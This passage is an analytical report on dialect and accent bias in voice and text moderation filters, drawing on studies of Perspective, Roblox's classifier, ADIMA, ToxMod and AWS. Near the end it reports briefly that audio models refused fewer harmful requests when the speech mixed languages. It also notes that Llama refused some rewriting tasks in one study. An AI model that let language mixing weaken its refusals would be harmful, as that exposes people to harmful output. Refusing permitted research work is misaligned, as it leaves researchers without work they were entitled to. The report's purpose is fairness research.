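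Tweets that share a word can still differ in what they say, so a stricter test gives a filter the same message in two varieties. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24, and Detoxify scored them at 0.03 and 0.76. Neither version contains anything offensive, so only the spelling can explain the difference. Natural pairs like this are scarce, so researchers have used software to produce them in large numbers.

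### Language models as judges

Platforms can also ask a large language model whether a message breaks the rules. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested five such models on 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. They took English statements that people had rated for toxicity and produced the other versions with translation software and grammatical rules. The models were sensitive to changes in dialect, but their most persistent problem was disagreement with the human ratings.

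A 2024 preprint of the paper covers three small models and gives results for each variety. The researchers sorted the ratings into three levels of toxicity and counted how often a model chose the same level as the human annotators. Of the 11 English varieties, all three models matched the annotators most often on standard English. For example, an Nvidia model matched the human rating for 63.5% of statements in standard English, 59.4% in AAE and 58.3% in Singaporean English. The differences were much larger in Finnish, where the same model matched 53.7% of ratings in the standard language but only 37% to 44% in the dialects.

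Another model, Aya-23, was about equally accurate in standard Finnish and its dialects, at 43% to 46%. Faisal and colleagues measured consistency as 100% minus the average gap in accuracy, so Aya-23 scored 99% for Finnish even though it was wrong more than half the time. Accuracy also combines false flags with missed violations, so these results do not show which of the two dialect speakers would face.

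For one part of the test, a Bengali speaker from Dhaka said the statements aloud in his or her own words, and Google's software transcribed the recordings. The Nvidia model was 6 points less accurate on the transcripts than on standard written Bengali, Aya-23 was less than 1 point less accurate, and the third model was slightly more accurate. Because there was only one speaker, and the Nvidia model gave many unusable answers in Bengali, these results don't establish how dialect and transcription errors combine.

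Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, had the language model Llama-3-8B rewrite 3,000 English posts in five varieties, then checked how often and in which direction the new wording changed four models' hate speech classifications. GPT-4 Turbo changed its classification of 8% to 11% of posts, depending on the variety, and the older GPT-3.5 changed 20% to 23%. Most of the models tended to reclassify hateful posts as not hateful. Harmless posts were most likely to be reclassified as hateful in the AAE and Jamaican versions. The same model can therefore wrongly flag harmless posts in a dialect and miss abuse in it.

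But the rewriting sometimes changed a post's meaning. The "British" version of a post about wanting to shoot children became a complaint about "whippersnappers" who deserved a "British bashing". A model that no longer called it hateful may have been responding to the milder threat. An "African American" version of a harmless remark about a procedure gained a line about having no time for "mess". In another 372 cases, Llama returned a polite refusal instead of a rewrite. If those refusals stayed in the test, a model that correctly called one harmless would appear to have missed hate speech.

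### Filters that err in opposite directions

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used better controls when they audited filters for image generators. These filters check the written request before an image is generated, so the test involved neither speech nor chat. The researchers took 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful requests in Mainstream US English and had GPT-5.4 translate each into five other varieties. These included Chicano English, a Spanish-influenced variety that many Mexican Americans speak, and Patois, which they call Jamaican English.

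The table shows the false positive rate of NSFW-T, an openly available filter, and the recall of OpenAI's moderation tool:

| Variety | NSFW-T: harmless requests flagged | OpenAI: harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream US English | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 29.8% |
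| Jamaican Patois | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged harmless requests in AAE twice as often as in Mainstream US English, and in Chicano English nearly three times as often, but in Patois only half as often. OpenAI's tool flagged almost no harmless requests in any variety, and its recall was lowest for Patois and AAE. Its recall was low even for Mainstream US English, partly because the researchers counted requests for logos and cartoon characters as harmful, and there is little reason for an abuse filter to block those. LatentGuard caught 52% of harmful requests in AAE and 37% in Mainstream US English. These flags were correct, though Kim, Choi and Kim call the difference over-flagging. LatentGuard also flagged more harmless requests in AAE, 8.1% compared with 3.8% in Mainstream US English.

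The direction of the error therefore depends on the filter as well as the dialect. An AAE speaker would face more false flags from NSFW-T and less protection from OpenAI's tool. A Patois speaker would get fewer false flags from NSFW-T than any other group in the test. A platform cannot use one filter's results to predict another's errors on the same speakers.

Filters might react to any unusual text, so the researchers also tested the original requests with random typing errors added. They added errors until the text differed from the original as much as the dialect version did, according to a model that represents the meaning of text as numbers. The typing errors changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain its reaction to AAE and Chicano English. But recall for OpenAI's tool fell by 2.8 points with the typing errors,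 compared with 4.6 points for the matching Patois text, which suggests that much of the extra harm it missed in Patois was due to unfamiliar text in general.

The audit also shows that a filter can penalize a dialect even when its annotators are unbiased. Kim, Choi and Kim retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T on Mainstream US English alone. Its false positive rates for the other varieties differed from the rate for Mainstream US English by 11.5 points on average, although the gap varied widely between training runs. The dialect versions kept the labels of the Mainstream US English originals, so no annotator could have judged them more harshly. The gap almost disappeared when dialect made up 1% of the training examples. However, this test was unusually easy because the same language model wrote the dialect examples for both training and testing.

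### What machine-made dialect leaves unproved

Translated pairs answer the profanity objection only if the translation changes nothing but the dialect. Kim, Choi and Kim checked this by having a different language model translate the dialect requests back. An automated judge found that 98.5% of the results had the same content as the originals. But translating back can remove what the first translation added. In one request, a boy's "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff" in the AAE version, and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. A translator would probably turn "sick" back into a neutral word, so the check could not show whether the filter reacted to AAE or to "sick".

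No native speakers checked the translations, and the researchers do not claim they represent how any community speaks. A language model asked for AAE may put more dialect features into a sentence than most people would use, or rely on stereotypes. The pairs are good evidence that a filter can judge the same request differently when the wording changes, but they cannot show how often it would make that mistake with real speakers.

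The results are also harder to apply to a cascade, because transcription would remove many of the written dialect features. GPT-5.4 used spellings such as "sittin'" and "comin'" to suggest pronunciation, but speech recognition software usually writes "sitting" and "coming" however the speaker says them. A filter that reacts to such spellings might therefore make fewer mistakes with transcripts than with typed messages. Dialect vocabulary and grammar are more likely to remain in the transcript, so the filter could still misjudge "what you talmbout, we finna win" even when the software transcribes every word correctly.

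## Classifiers and language models that judge the audio directly

A system that judges audio without transcribing it seems to avoid both transcription errors and biased text filters. The simplest reason to use one is speed. Roblox says that transcribing all of its voice chat would be too slow and take too much computing power. It instead developed a compact audio model that needed 50 milliseconds to process each second of speech.

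Sound also contains information that a transcript loses, such as the Jamaican player's laugh. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) argues that pitch and rhythm often signal abuse, and that speech recognition makes many errors on informal, mixed-language speech full of swearing. *ADIMA* (Gupta, Sharon and colleagues, 2022) adds that swear words are rare in the recordings used to train speech recognition, and that people often don't pronounce them clearly or completely. This fits An and colleagues' finding that Whisper got hateful words wrong more often than other words.

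But the audio contains the speaker's accent as well as the laugh. An accent can affect a model's output even if the model transcribes nothing, as it did with the language identifiers that Kim and colleagues tested. Whether a moderation model treats an accent as a sign of abuse depends largely on the labels in its training data.

When a cascade flags "me I go kill you", a moderator can compare the transcript with the clip and find the mistake. A classifier that returns only a score, such as 0.62 for bullying, gives the moderator no words to check. Roblox has been exploring a version of its classifier that also detects selected keywords, partly to give players some context when it penalizes them.

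### How Roblox trained its classifier

Roblox began with almost no voice recordings that people had labelled for violations. It estimated that collecting the thousands of hours it needed for each language would take years, so it labelled speech with its filter for written chat, which it had trained on messages labelled by people.

Roblox used software to split voice chat into short clips at silences. An openly available ASR model then transcribed each clip. The text filter, which combined a small language model with pattern-matching rules, used the transcript to label the clip as profanity, bullying, discrimination, dating, another violation or no violation. Roblox ran this cascade over tens of thousands of hours of speech, then trained a faster audio model on the clips and labels to imitate the cascade's decisions.

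Roblox tried three versions of the audio model. The first, an existing speech model trained further on 2,300 hours of labelled voice chat, was accurate but too slow, taking 102 milliseconds to process each second of speech. The second was smaller and trained from scratch on 7,000 hours. The third was trained on 4,000 hours to imitate the output of part of Whisper, and took only 50 milliseconds.

Roblox considered the machine-made labels good enough for training but not for the final test, so its human moderators labelled the test clips. On an English test set with many violations, the classifier scored over 0.95 out of 1 for precision and recall combined. That score pools all speakers and violation types, so it does not show how well the classifier handled any particular accent or dialect.

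### How a transcription error can reach a model that never transcribes

The finished model produces no transcripts, but its training labels came from them. Errors could therefore pass from the ASR into the model. This is an inference from how Roblox built the system, as nobody has published a measurement of it. With the Jamaican player's sentence, it could happen as follows:

1. The player says "Good game, but mi a go kill yuh next round" and laughs. If there is a pause after "good game", the software may cut the sentence in two, leaving the friendly opening in a different clip.
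2. The ASR transcribes the second clip as "me I go kill you next round".
3. The text filter has the words "kill you" but not the laugh, and labels the clip as bullying.
4. The audio model receives the sound of the clip, including the laugh, with "bullying" as the correct answer.

From enough clips like this, the model would learn to label friendly talk in Patois as bullying. It can also learn to miss violations. If the ASR transcribes a real threat as "call you", the filter labels the clip as harmless, and the audio model learns to miss similar-sounding threats.

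Roblox says its models were robust to some noise in the labels. That is plausible for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not for errors that recur with one group of speakers. To take invented figures, suppose the training data contains 1,000 harmless clips of Patois banter that the model can't tell apart, and the filter has labelled 300 of them as bullying. Roblox trained its first model with binary cross-entropy, a formula that penalizes a model more the further its score is from the label. If the model gives all of these clips the same score *s*, its average penalty is

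L(s) = −0.3 ln(s) − 0.7 ln(1 − s)

This is lowest at s = 0.3, the share of clips with the wrong label. With a threshold of 0.25, the system would then flag all 1,000 clips, more than three times as many as the text filter did. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag none. If instead 3% of everyone's harmless clips were mislabeled at random, harmless clips would score about 0.03 and neither threshold would flag them.

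The same calculation applies to missed violations. If the filter recognized only 40 of 100 similar threats in Patois, the model would give them all a score of 0.4, and the system would miss every one at a threshold of 0.5. Roblox says it began with conservative thresholds for warnings, which makes such misses more likely.

A real model can distinguish between clips better than this, so it could also be fairer than its labels. The ASR probably transcribes many American players correctly, and the text filter may correctly label much of their joking as harmless. If laughter is common in those clips, the model might learn to treat laughter as a sign of harmless speech, and do the same for clips in Patois. Testing the classifier separately on each dialect would show which effect is stronger.

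Roblox has since added human labels to the training data. According to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026), the latest version was trained on 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech and 29,000 hours of human-labelled speech, about 10% of the total. In the Patois example, adding correctly labelled clips at that rate would add 116 to the original 1,000, and the score would fall only from 0.30 to 0.27 (300 / 1,116), still above the lower threshold.

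The effect would be greater if Roblox gave the human labels more weight or collected them where the machine labels were worst, but it has not said how it combined the two. The effect would also depend on who did the labelling. Sap and colleagues found that annotators judged AAE less harshly when they knew it was AAE, and someone unfamiliar with Patois could make the same mistake as the text filter. Roblox tests every version on human-labelled data, but its headline result, 61% recall at a false positive rate of 1%, is an average weighted by how much players speak each language.

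### Audio against transcripts in ten Indian languages

The ADIMA dataset allows a more direct comparison between the two approaches. Gupta, Sharon and colleagues, who worked for the Indian social network ShareChat, collected 11,775 clips of about 20 seconds from its public voice chatrooms, with 6,446 users speaking ten languages. Three annotators for each language labelled a clip as abusive if it contained swear words or other abusive phrases, and 43% of the clips did.

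Sharon, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual and Multimodal Abuse Detection*, compared the best audio models from the original ADIMA study with a cascade. For each language, the cascade used an ASR model trained on that language, followed by a text classifier. The table shows the percentage of clips that each approach classified correctly:

| Language | Audio model | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
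| Kannada | 83% | 58% |
| Haryanvi | 81% | 68% |
| Gujarati | 81% | 69% |
| Malayalam | 86% | 77% |
| Bengali | 81% | 76% |
| Punjabi | 82% | 78% |
| Bhojpuri | 76% | 73% |
| Odia | 83% | 82% |
| Hindi | 80% | 79% |
| Tamil | 81% | 82% |

The audio models were more accurate in nine of the ten languages, and their accuracy varied much less between languages. The cascade's accuracy of 58% for Kannada was little better than calling every clip harmless, which would be right for 57% of the whole collection.

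India's census counts Haryanvi and Bhojpuri as forms of Hindi, so comparing their results with Hindi's is the closest the study comes to comparing dialects. The cascade was 11 points less accurate on Haryanvi than on Hindi, and 6 points less on Bhojpuri. The audio model was about as accurate on Haryanvi as on Hindi, and 3 points less accurate on Bhojpuri. Skipping the transcript seems to have removed most of the gap for these varieties.

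Sharon and colleagues suggest that the ASR models had not learned swear words and could not follow speakers who switched languages, but say confirming this would take a closer study. The comparison slightly favours the audio models because it uses the best of several audio models for each language. The cascades date from 2022, and better speech recognition might have closed much of the gap. Where the cascade worked well, as in Hindi and Tamil, the audio models had little or no advantage.

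### What the audio models listen for

Gupta, Sharon and colleagues also trained models on one language and tested them on another. They scored the models with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for both abusive and harmless clips on a scale from 0 to 100. A model trained only on Tamil scored 83.4 on Punjabi, slightly better than the 82.0 of a model trained on Punjabi, although the two languages belong to different families. The researchers suspect that the models relied on pitch, loudness and emotion instead of words.

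Sankaran and colleagues got a similar result with CLAP, a model trained to match sounds with English descriptions. They trained a classifier on CLAP's output for nine of the languages and tested it on the tenth. The average score was 76.8, the same as when the training data included all ten. Having labelled examples mattered far more than having them in the test language. Without any labelled examples, CLAP had to choose between "This audio contains abusive speech" and a matching description of normal speech, and the average score was 54. Different wording raised it to as much as 66.

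Sharon and colleagues reduced each clip to basic sound measurements, such as its energy at each frequency. In all five languages they tested this way, a classifier using only these measurements came within 1.4 points of one using a full speech model. They call the measurements "emotion" features and conclude that abusive people tend to sound angry. But the measurements also reflect vowels, voices and microphones, so a model could use them to recognize an accent. The result suggests that a classifier can do well without identifying the words, but does not show that it relies on anger.

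Two features of the dataset may also have made the test easier. About 1,500 users appear in more than one clip, and the researchers divided the clips between training and testing at random, so a model may have learned to recognize certain people. The clips came from conversations that users had reported as abusive, and speech in ordinary chatrooms, where people also shout for fun, could be harder to classify.

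If the models do rely on delivery, a classifier might catch some harassment in Patois without any training on Patois. It might also flag a harmless speaker whose usual way of talking resembles what it has learned to treat as abuse. Sharon and colleagues suggest that false flags may arise when someone expresses frustration, or swears for emphasis or humour. ADIMA can't measure false flags for humorous swearing, because its annotators labelled any clip containing a swear word as abusive, whatever the speaker meant. It also doesn't settle how such models treat different dialects. Sankaran and colleagues list the lack of a fairness analysis across speakers and dialects among their study's limitations.

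### Harmless words and hostile delivery

*Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 32,561 English clips for studying delivery separately from words. In 6,728 of them, the words are harmless and only the delivery is toxic, for example sarcastic or menacing. About 40% of the clips are synthetic. Audio language models first labeled the real recordings, and human annotators then checked both the real and synthetic clips.

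The researchers trained a classifier to recognize whether the words, the delivery or both made a clip toxic. On a measure that combines precision and recall, it scored 83 out of 100 at detecting toxic delivery. General-purpose audio language models scored much lower, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 20, Qwen2-Audio at 4 and GPT-4o Audio below 1. These models received the tone of voice along with the words but rarely identified it as what made a clip toxic. If they also fail to use tone as evidence that a speaker is joking, including the Jamaican player's laugh in the audio would not help much.

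The specialized classifier was less reliable on recordings from another dataset. It caught 81% of the toxic clips, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic clips and on harmless ones) was 72.3%, which implies that it flagged about 36% of the harmless clips. GPT-4o Audio flagged about 10% of the harmless clips but caught only 49% of the toxic ones. Some of these flags may be correct, because the second dataset's labels depend only on the words, so a menacing "nice to see you" would be labeled harmless. Even so, a classifier that flagged close to a third of harmless speech would be useless in voice chat.

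Ba and colleagues made the synthetic clips by choosing character voices likely to sound toxic. Their choices reflect one idea of what menace or sarcasm sounds like, so a classifier trained on the clips could misjudge a speaker from a community where the same intonation is normal. Two experts agreed closely on the labels, but speakers of other dialects might hear the clips differently. The main results compare types of toxicity, not accents.

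### Do models mistake some speakers for angry?

Any system that uses tone could mistake a group's ordinary way of speaking for anger. This could matter even if the system doesn't penalize anger itself. ToxMod, for example, uses signs such as shouting to choose which conversations to examine closely, so the mistake could lead it to examine that group's conversations more often.

No published study seems to have measured how often speech-emotion software wrongly labels speakers of different English dialects as angry. The closest evidence compares speakers by race. *Gender and racial bias issues in a commercial "tone of voice" analysis* (Holliday and Reed, 2025) tested Halo, an Amazon wristband that told wearers how their voice might sound to others. The researchers recorded 58 Black and white people from the American Midwest reading the same three passages and played the recordings to the device.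 Halo described Black men as "irritated" 129 times and Black women as "condescending" 51 times, but never used either word for any other group.

These labels were rare. Halo labelled Black men "interested" 17,721 times. The study included only ten Black men, so one or two voices could account for every "irritated" label. Halo used "miserable", "afraid" and "anxious" only for white women, so the negative labels were not confined to Black speakers.

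Halo's energy scores were about half a point lower for Black speakers on a 100-point scale. By the researchers' own figures, that is about a seventh of a standard deviation, much smaller than the moderate effect they report. Their significance tests also treat hundreds of thousands of scored utterances from only 58 people as independent. The passages contained no AAE grammar, and Amazon stopped supporting the device in 2023. The study suggests that software can label voices differently when the words are the same, but gives little idea of how often a moderation system would do so.

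The evidence on dialect is stronger for text. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion-detection software on tweets from the Los Angeles area. For tweets with many AAE features, the correct labels came only from African American annotators fluent in the dialect. Among tweets that weren't angry, SpanEmo, a popular model, detected anger in 25% of those in General American English and 60% of those in AAE. A voice system that applied such a model to transcripts could make the same mistake, but the result doesn't show how a model would judge the sound of AAE.

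Other speech studies compare languages rather than dialects. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (Borre, Wold and colleagues, 2025) asked 24 teenagers and older adults to act out emotions in Danish and English, and found no significant difference in how the software responded to the two languages. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and acted anger may be easier to recognize than real anger.

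Human listeners also differ in the emotions they hear. In *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026), Chinese listeners were slightly better than German ones at identifying anger, and German listeners were better at identifying sadness. Both groups were generally more accurate than the software. Emotion software usually learns from labels that listeners provide, so what it classifies as anger may depend on who those listeners were.

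### Accent and the judgement of audio language models

The clearest evidence that accent can affect a model's judgement, and not just its transcript, comes from a University of Washington study reported in *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026). The study tested four audio language models on speakers with five English accents who read the same scripts. Models from Google and OpenAI gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British speakers. The models had transcribed the speech accurately, so mishearing is unlikely to explain the difference.

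The study tested job interviews and speaking tests, not moderation. A speaking test may legitimately assess pronunciation, which could justify some difference in scores, but there is no such justification when deciding whether someone made a threat. Moderation prompts also usually ask for a yes-or-no decision about a specific rule, which may leave less room for a general impression of the speaker than an interview score does, so it is unclear whether accent would affect moderation decisions as much.

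Other studies suggest that the effect depends heavily on the task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much the answers of audio language models varied with a speaker's accent. In a collection of recordings by 24 second-language speakers, the variation was largest when the models gave advice, at 8.3 on the study's scale, and smallest when they reviewed job candidates, at 2.0. The University of Washington study did find bias in interviews, but it used different tests and speakers, so the two results don't contradict each other. Even so, results from one task can't be assumed to apply to another. *VIBE* also found that the models most affected by accent on one collection tended to be the most affected on another, so the choice of model matters too.

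The size of the effect also varied between models in *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026). One model's answers scored 0.59 points lower for helpfulness when the speaker had an Eastern European accent rather than a Southern British one. For another model, the largest gap between any two of the six accents was 0.14 points. When a language model picked the best and worst answers from small groups, none of the accents differed significantly from Mainstream US English. The models were about equally polite to speakers of all accents, so checking only for rudeness would have missed the differences in helpfulness.

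*VoiceBBQ* (2025) used spoken questions designed to reveal stereotypes. On questions about race and social class that had a clear answer, LLaMA-Omni was right 39% of the time when the voice had an American accent and 63% when it had a British one. Qwen2-Audio was right about 95% of the time with either accent. In six other categories, including age and nationality, LLaMA-Omni's accuracy on questions with a clear answer differed by less than 2 points between the two accents.

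Accent mattered very little in tests of factual knowledge. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports that one model answered between 78.8% and 80.5% of English multiple-choice questions correctly for American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answers lowered its accuracy by up to 5.3 points, more than any difference between accents. Accent could have more influence on moderation, because deciding whether "I'm going to kill you" is a joke requires judging the speaker's intentions, whereas a quiz question has a fixed answer.

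None of these accent tests required a model to apply a platform's rules. A related safety task provides some evidence on code-switching. In *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026), nine audio models refused an average of 82% of harmful requests spoken in a single language but only 70% of those that mixed two languages other than English.

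## Which languages and varieties a voice filter covers

A voice filter is dependable only on speech like the speech its developers trained and tested it on, so a platform needs to know which languages and varieties that includes. Most companies publish only a list of supported languages, and "supported" could mean several things. A company that lists Arabic may have done nothing more than list it, or it may have tested the filter on Arabic speech and know how often it is wrong. Support could also mean that the filter works about as well in Arabic as in the language it handles best. The company may have gone further and tested Moroccan and Iraqi Arabic separately, along with speech that mixes Arabic and French.

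### Roblox's results by language

The most detailed public results for voice moderation are in the model card that Roblox published with the 2026 version of its classifier. The card lists 30 languages and gives recall and precision for each, counting Croatian and Serbian as one. For every language, Roblox set the threshold at the point where the classifier flagged 1% of harmless test clips. The average risk of a false flag is therefore the same in each test, and the languages differ in how many violations the classifier catches. These are six of the 29 results:

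| Language | Recall | Violations missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 75.2% | 248 |
| English | 67.9% | 321 |
| Spanish | 59.7% | 403 |
| Russian | 37.7% | 623 |
| Arabic | 30.2% | 698 |
| Czech | 29.5% | 705 |

The classifier is more than twice as likely to miss abuse in Czech as in English. In 16 of the 29 results, it misses more than half of violations. Only Thai, English, Tagalog and German come within 10 points of Polish. If every result counted equally, the classifier would catch 48% of violations on average, compared with Roblox's weighted figure of 61%.

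Roblox built the classifier for English first. According to Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model*, English recall rose from 30.9% in the first version to 59.1% in the second, released in 2025. The classifier now does about as well in Arabic as it did in English in 2024, though the comparison is rough because Roblox has since added types of violation and may have changed its test recordings. A head start does not explain all the differences between languages, since Polish, Thai and Tagalog, added in 2026, already have higher recall than Italian, Portuguese and Japanese, which Roblox added a year earlier.

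A voice filter with low recall can still be useful. The first version of Roblox's filter caught less than a third of the violations in English, but after Roblox launched it and began notifying players of violations, the company recorded a drop of more than 50% in US abuse reports per hour of speech. Catching some abuse may discourage more of it, although Roblox does not separate the classifier's effect from that of other changes.

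### Why precision can't be compared across languages

Roblox reports a precision of 79.5% for Arabic and 68.5% for English, which seems to mean that a flag in Arabic is more trustworthy. The difference actually comes from the test recordings, since precision rises with the share of violations in them. If *v* is the share of clips that are violations, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate, precision is

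P = vR / (vR + (1 − v)F)

Roblox does not give *v*, but anyone can work it out from the other three numbers:

v = PF / (PF + R(1 − P))

Violations make up about 3% of the English test set (0.00685 / (0.00685 + 0.679 × 0.315)) and about 20% of the Polish one (0.00949 / (0.00949 + 0.752 × 0.051)). In 10,000 English test clips, the classifier would catch about 210 violations and wrongly flag 97 harmless clips. In 10,000 Polish clips, it would catch about 1,490 and wrongly flag 80. Precision for Polish reaches 94.9% mainly because violations are over six times as common in its test set.

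The last column of this table shows what precision would be if every test set had the same share of violations as the English one:

| Language | Published precision | Violations in test set | Precision at the English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 94.9% | 20% | 70.7% |
| English | 68.5% | 3% | 68.5% |
| Arabic | 79.5% | 11% | 49.2% |
| Czech | 67.1% | 6% | 48.6% |

If violations were equally common in both languages, about half of the Arabic flags would be wrong, compared with about a third of the English ones. Everyday chat probably contains fewer violations than any of these test sets. If one clip in 200 broke the rules, about 75% of the English flags and 87% of the Arabic ones would be wrong.

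Recall does not depend on the share of violations in this way, but it does depend on which violations are in the test. If Roblox found its Polish examples through player reports, they may include many shouted obscenities, which are easier to detect than a quiet threat. An easier test could therefore explain part of Polish's lead over English. But a test set rich in violations does not guarantee a good result. The classifier misses most of the violations in the Russian set, where they make up about 17% of the examples by the same calculation.

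### One figure for a whole language

Roblox publishes a single recall figure for English, 67.9%, which covers speakers from Lagos, Glasgow and Atlanta. Recall could vary widely between groups of speakers without changing that average. If 95% of the English violations came from speakers for whom recall was 70%, it could be as low as 28% for the rest, who would then get less protection than speakers of any language on Roblox's list. Nothing suggests that the real split looks like this, but the published figure can't rule it out.

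Roblox publishes one figure for Arabic, whose spoken varieties differ so much that a Moroccan and an Iraqi may struggle to understand each other. It also publishes one figure for Chinese and does not say whether the recordings include Cantonese. It publishes no results for code-switching between any languages.

The 1% false positive rate is also an average, and it holds only if the platform uses the right threshold for each language. The classifier includes a language detector to help with choosing the threshold. But Kim and colleagues found that another language identifier often mistook accented English for the speaker's first language. A platform that relied on a detector with the same weakness could apply a Turkish or Thai threshold to some people speaking English.

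The list has no Hindi, Vietnamese or Swahili, no other language of South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, and no creole. The classifier still scores clips in these languages, but Roblox publishes nothing about how accurate those scores are. The language detector has no label for Patois and might well treat it as English, so the Jamaican player's "mi a go kill yuh" would probably have to pass the English threshold. Some abuse in unlisted languages may be detectable from the delivery, as the tests on Indian languages suggested, but the model in those tests was trained on languages from the same country and chatrooms.

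The best-documented harm from poor language coverage involves the moderation of written posts, not voice chat. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), who tested text filters in eleven languages, summarize two cases in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. In the first, outside reviewers whom Facebook hired to examine its role in Myanmar found that it did too little before 2018 to keep people from using the platform to incite violence there. In 2023, Amnesty International reported that during the conflict in northern Ethiopia, Meta's moderation systems failed to detect and respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans, while its algorithms spread such posts further. Sabadin and colleagues write that the people most exposed in both countries spoke the languages that the systems served least. Poor coverage was only part of the problem in Ethiopia, since better filters would not have changed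 what the algorithms promoted.

### What other companies publish

Modulate lists 18 languages for its product ToxMod, including Hindi and Bengali, and counts Mandarin and Cantonese as one. It announced the list in *ToxMod Now Fights Voice Chat Toxicity In 18 Different Languages* (March 2023). English was then in full release, with coverage of every type of harm, which Modulate called "battle-tested". Spanish was in beta, meaning that it performed nearly as well as English in Modulate's internal tests. The other 16 were in alpha, which focused on "the most egregious harms". In the same announcement, Modulate promised speakers of all 18 languages "the same level of protection", which can't have been true of languages in alpha.

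Support for some of those languages has probably advanced since then. Modulate's product page, *proactive harm detection for real-time conversations*, still advertises 18 languages and says that ToxMod can follow conversations that mix them. But ToxMod sends each incident to a moderator who works in the detected language, so a threat made half in English and half in Spanish could reach someone who understands only half of it.

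To add a language, Modulate starts with openly available models and trains them further on its own recordings of game chat. Fluent speakers then rate the transcripts and scores for a sample of speech, according to Modulate's *Making ToxMod Multilingual*. For Korean, one of Modulate's engineers supplied the first list of common insults. The process can take as little as two weeks, which may be enough to find obvious mistakes but leaves little time to collect speech from several regions and test the models on each. Modulate says the process makes its models perform "equitably across languages", but it does not publish error rates that would let others check.

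A game may also use fewer languages than its supplier offers. Call of Duty uses ToxMod, but in November 2025 the game listed only English, Spanish, Portuguese, French and German for voice moderation, with Italian to follow. Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) announced text filters in 20 languages for the launch of Black Ops 6, which had voice moderation in five. In the other 15, a player's text would have been filtered but their speech would not.

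Coverage also depends on where someone plays. The 2024 report described voice moderation as available worldwide except in Asia, but players in Australia and New Zealand were still waiting for it a year later, even though English was already supported. Call of Duty counts Africa as covered, but all six supported languages are European in origin, so the filter was not built for players there who speak Yoruba or Swahili.

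*Profanity Filtering Expanded Language Support* (2025), from the speech recognition company Deepgram, lists Indian, Australian and New Zealand English alongside the American and British varieties, and Swiss German alongside German. The list applies only to detecting swear words in transcripts, and it does not show how well the filter works for each variety. The English labels also stand for countries, so "en-US" includes both Mainstream US English and African American English (AAE).

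### A fairness test by speaker group

AWS (2023), Amazon's cloud computing division, is the only one of these companies to report results by speaker group. Its Transcribe Toxicity Detection service combines a transcript with features of the sound, such as tone and pitch. AWS tested it on harmless natural speech from people in 65 demographic groups. The service classified at least 94% of the examples as harmless in every group and every combination of groups, such as men of Asian ancestry. AWS says the speaker groups it considers include speakers of regional dialects, such as those of New York City and the Lowland South, and native and non-native speakers.

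A minimum of 94% allows a false positive rate of up to 6% and doesn't show how much that rate differs between groups. The service could wrongly flag 6% of one group's harmless speech and 0.5% of another's, a twelvefold difference, and AWS's statement would still be true. Errors also add up over a conversation. AWS calculates that a harmless speaker has a 23% chance of a penalty within five turns, which it calls low. That figure corresponds to a false positive rate of 5% per turn (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). At 6%, the chance would be 27%. Like Rec Room's calculation, this one assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't fit errors caused by a person's dialect.

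AWS did not measure missed violations by speaker group. It used synthetic speech to avoid asking people to read abuse aloud, and compared results by the group the abuse mentioned. At a threshold of 0.6, the service caught at least 61% of toxic statements for each of 13 identity groups. The results give some indication of how well it detects insults to women or disabled people, but not of whether it catches a threat made in a Southern accent.

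In describing its goals, AWS lists "grammar and pronunciation" among the differences that help to separate toxic speech from harmless speech, and "dialects and accents" among the differences that the service should ignore. But grammar and pronunciation are much of what makes a dialect or an accent, so a model can't fully use the first pair while ignoring the second.

The test applies to the version that AWS released in November 2023. According to the current AWS documentation, *Detecting toxic speech*, the service still works only on recordings in US English, so it can't moderate live chat. But AWS says more about differences among US English speakers than Roblox does about differences among speakers of any of its 30 languages.

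### Audits by outsiders

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of a deployed voice filter by accent or dialect. The closest studies are *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) and *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (November 2026). The first audited AutoMod, the streaming platform Twitch's filter for written chat, and found that it missed many hateful messages, mostly because it ignored context. It left sound and video to future research. The second compares error rates between groups for a classifier that combines video, audio and text, and says earlier audits had not examined this setting.

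*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two commercial audio language models on spoken questions in four accents, but did not test moderation. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly for speakers of General American English, 91.2% for Indian English, 89.6% for Spanish-accented English and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented English. Accuracy for Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live followed the same order, from 94.6% down to 89.8%. Both models' error rates were nearly twice as high for the Mandarin accent as for the General American one. The gap could be larger in moderation, which depends more on judging a speaker's intentions.

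Roblox's classifier would be the easiest to audit, because anyone can download it. Researchers could run it on the collections of accented English they already use to test speech recognition and count how many harmless clips it flags for each accent. People reading sentences aloud sound little like people playing a game, so the results would probably understate the problem. Measuring missed violations would be harder, because it would require recordings of real or acted abuse in each accent, a kind of recording AWS chose not to make. The version Roblox runs on its own platform may also differ from the one it gives away.

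### What European law requires
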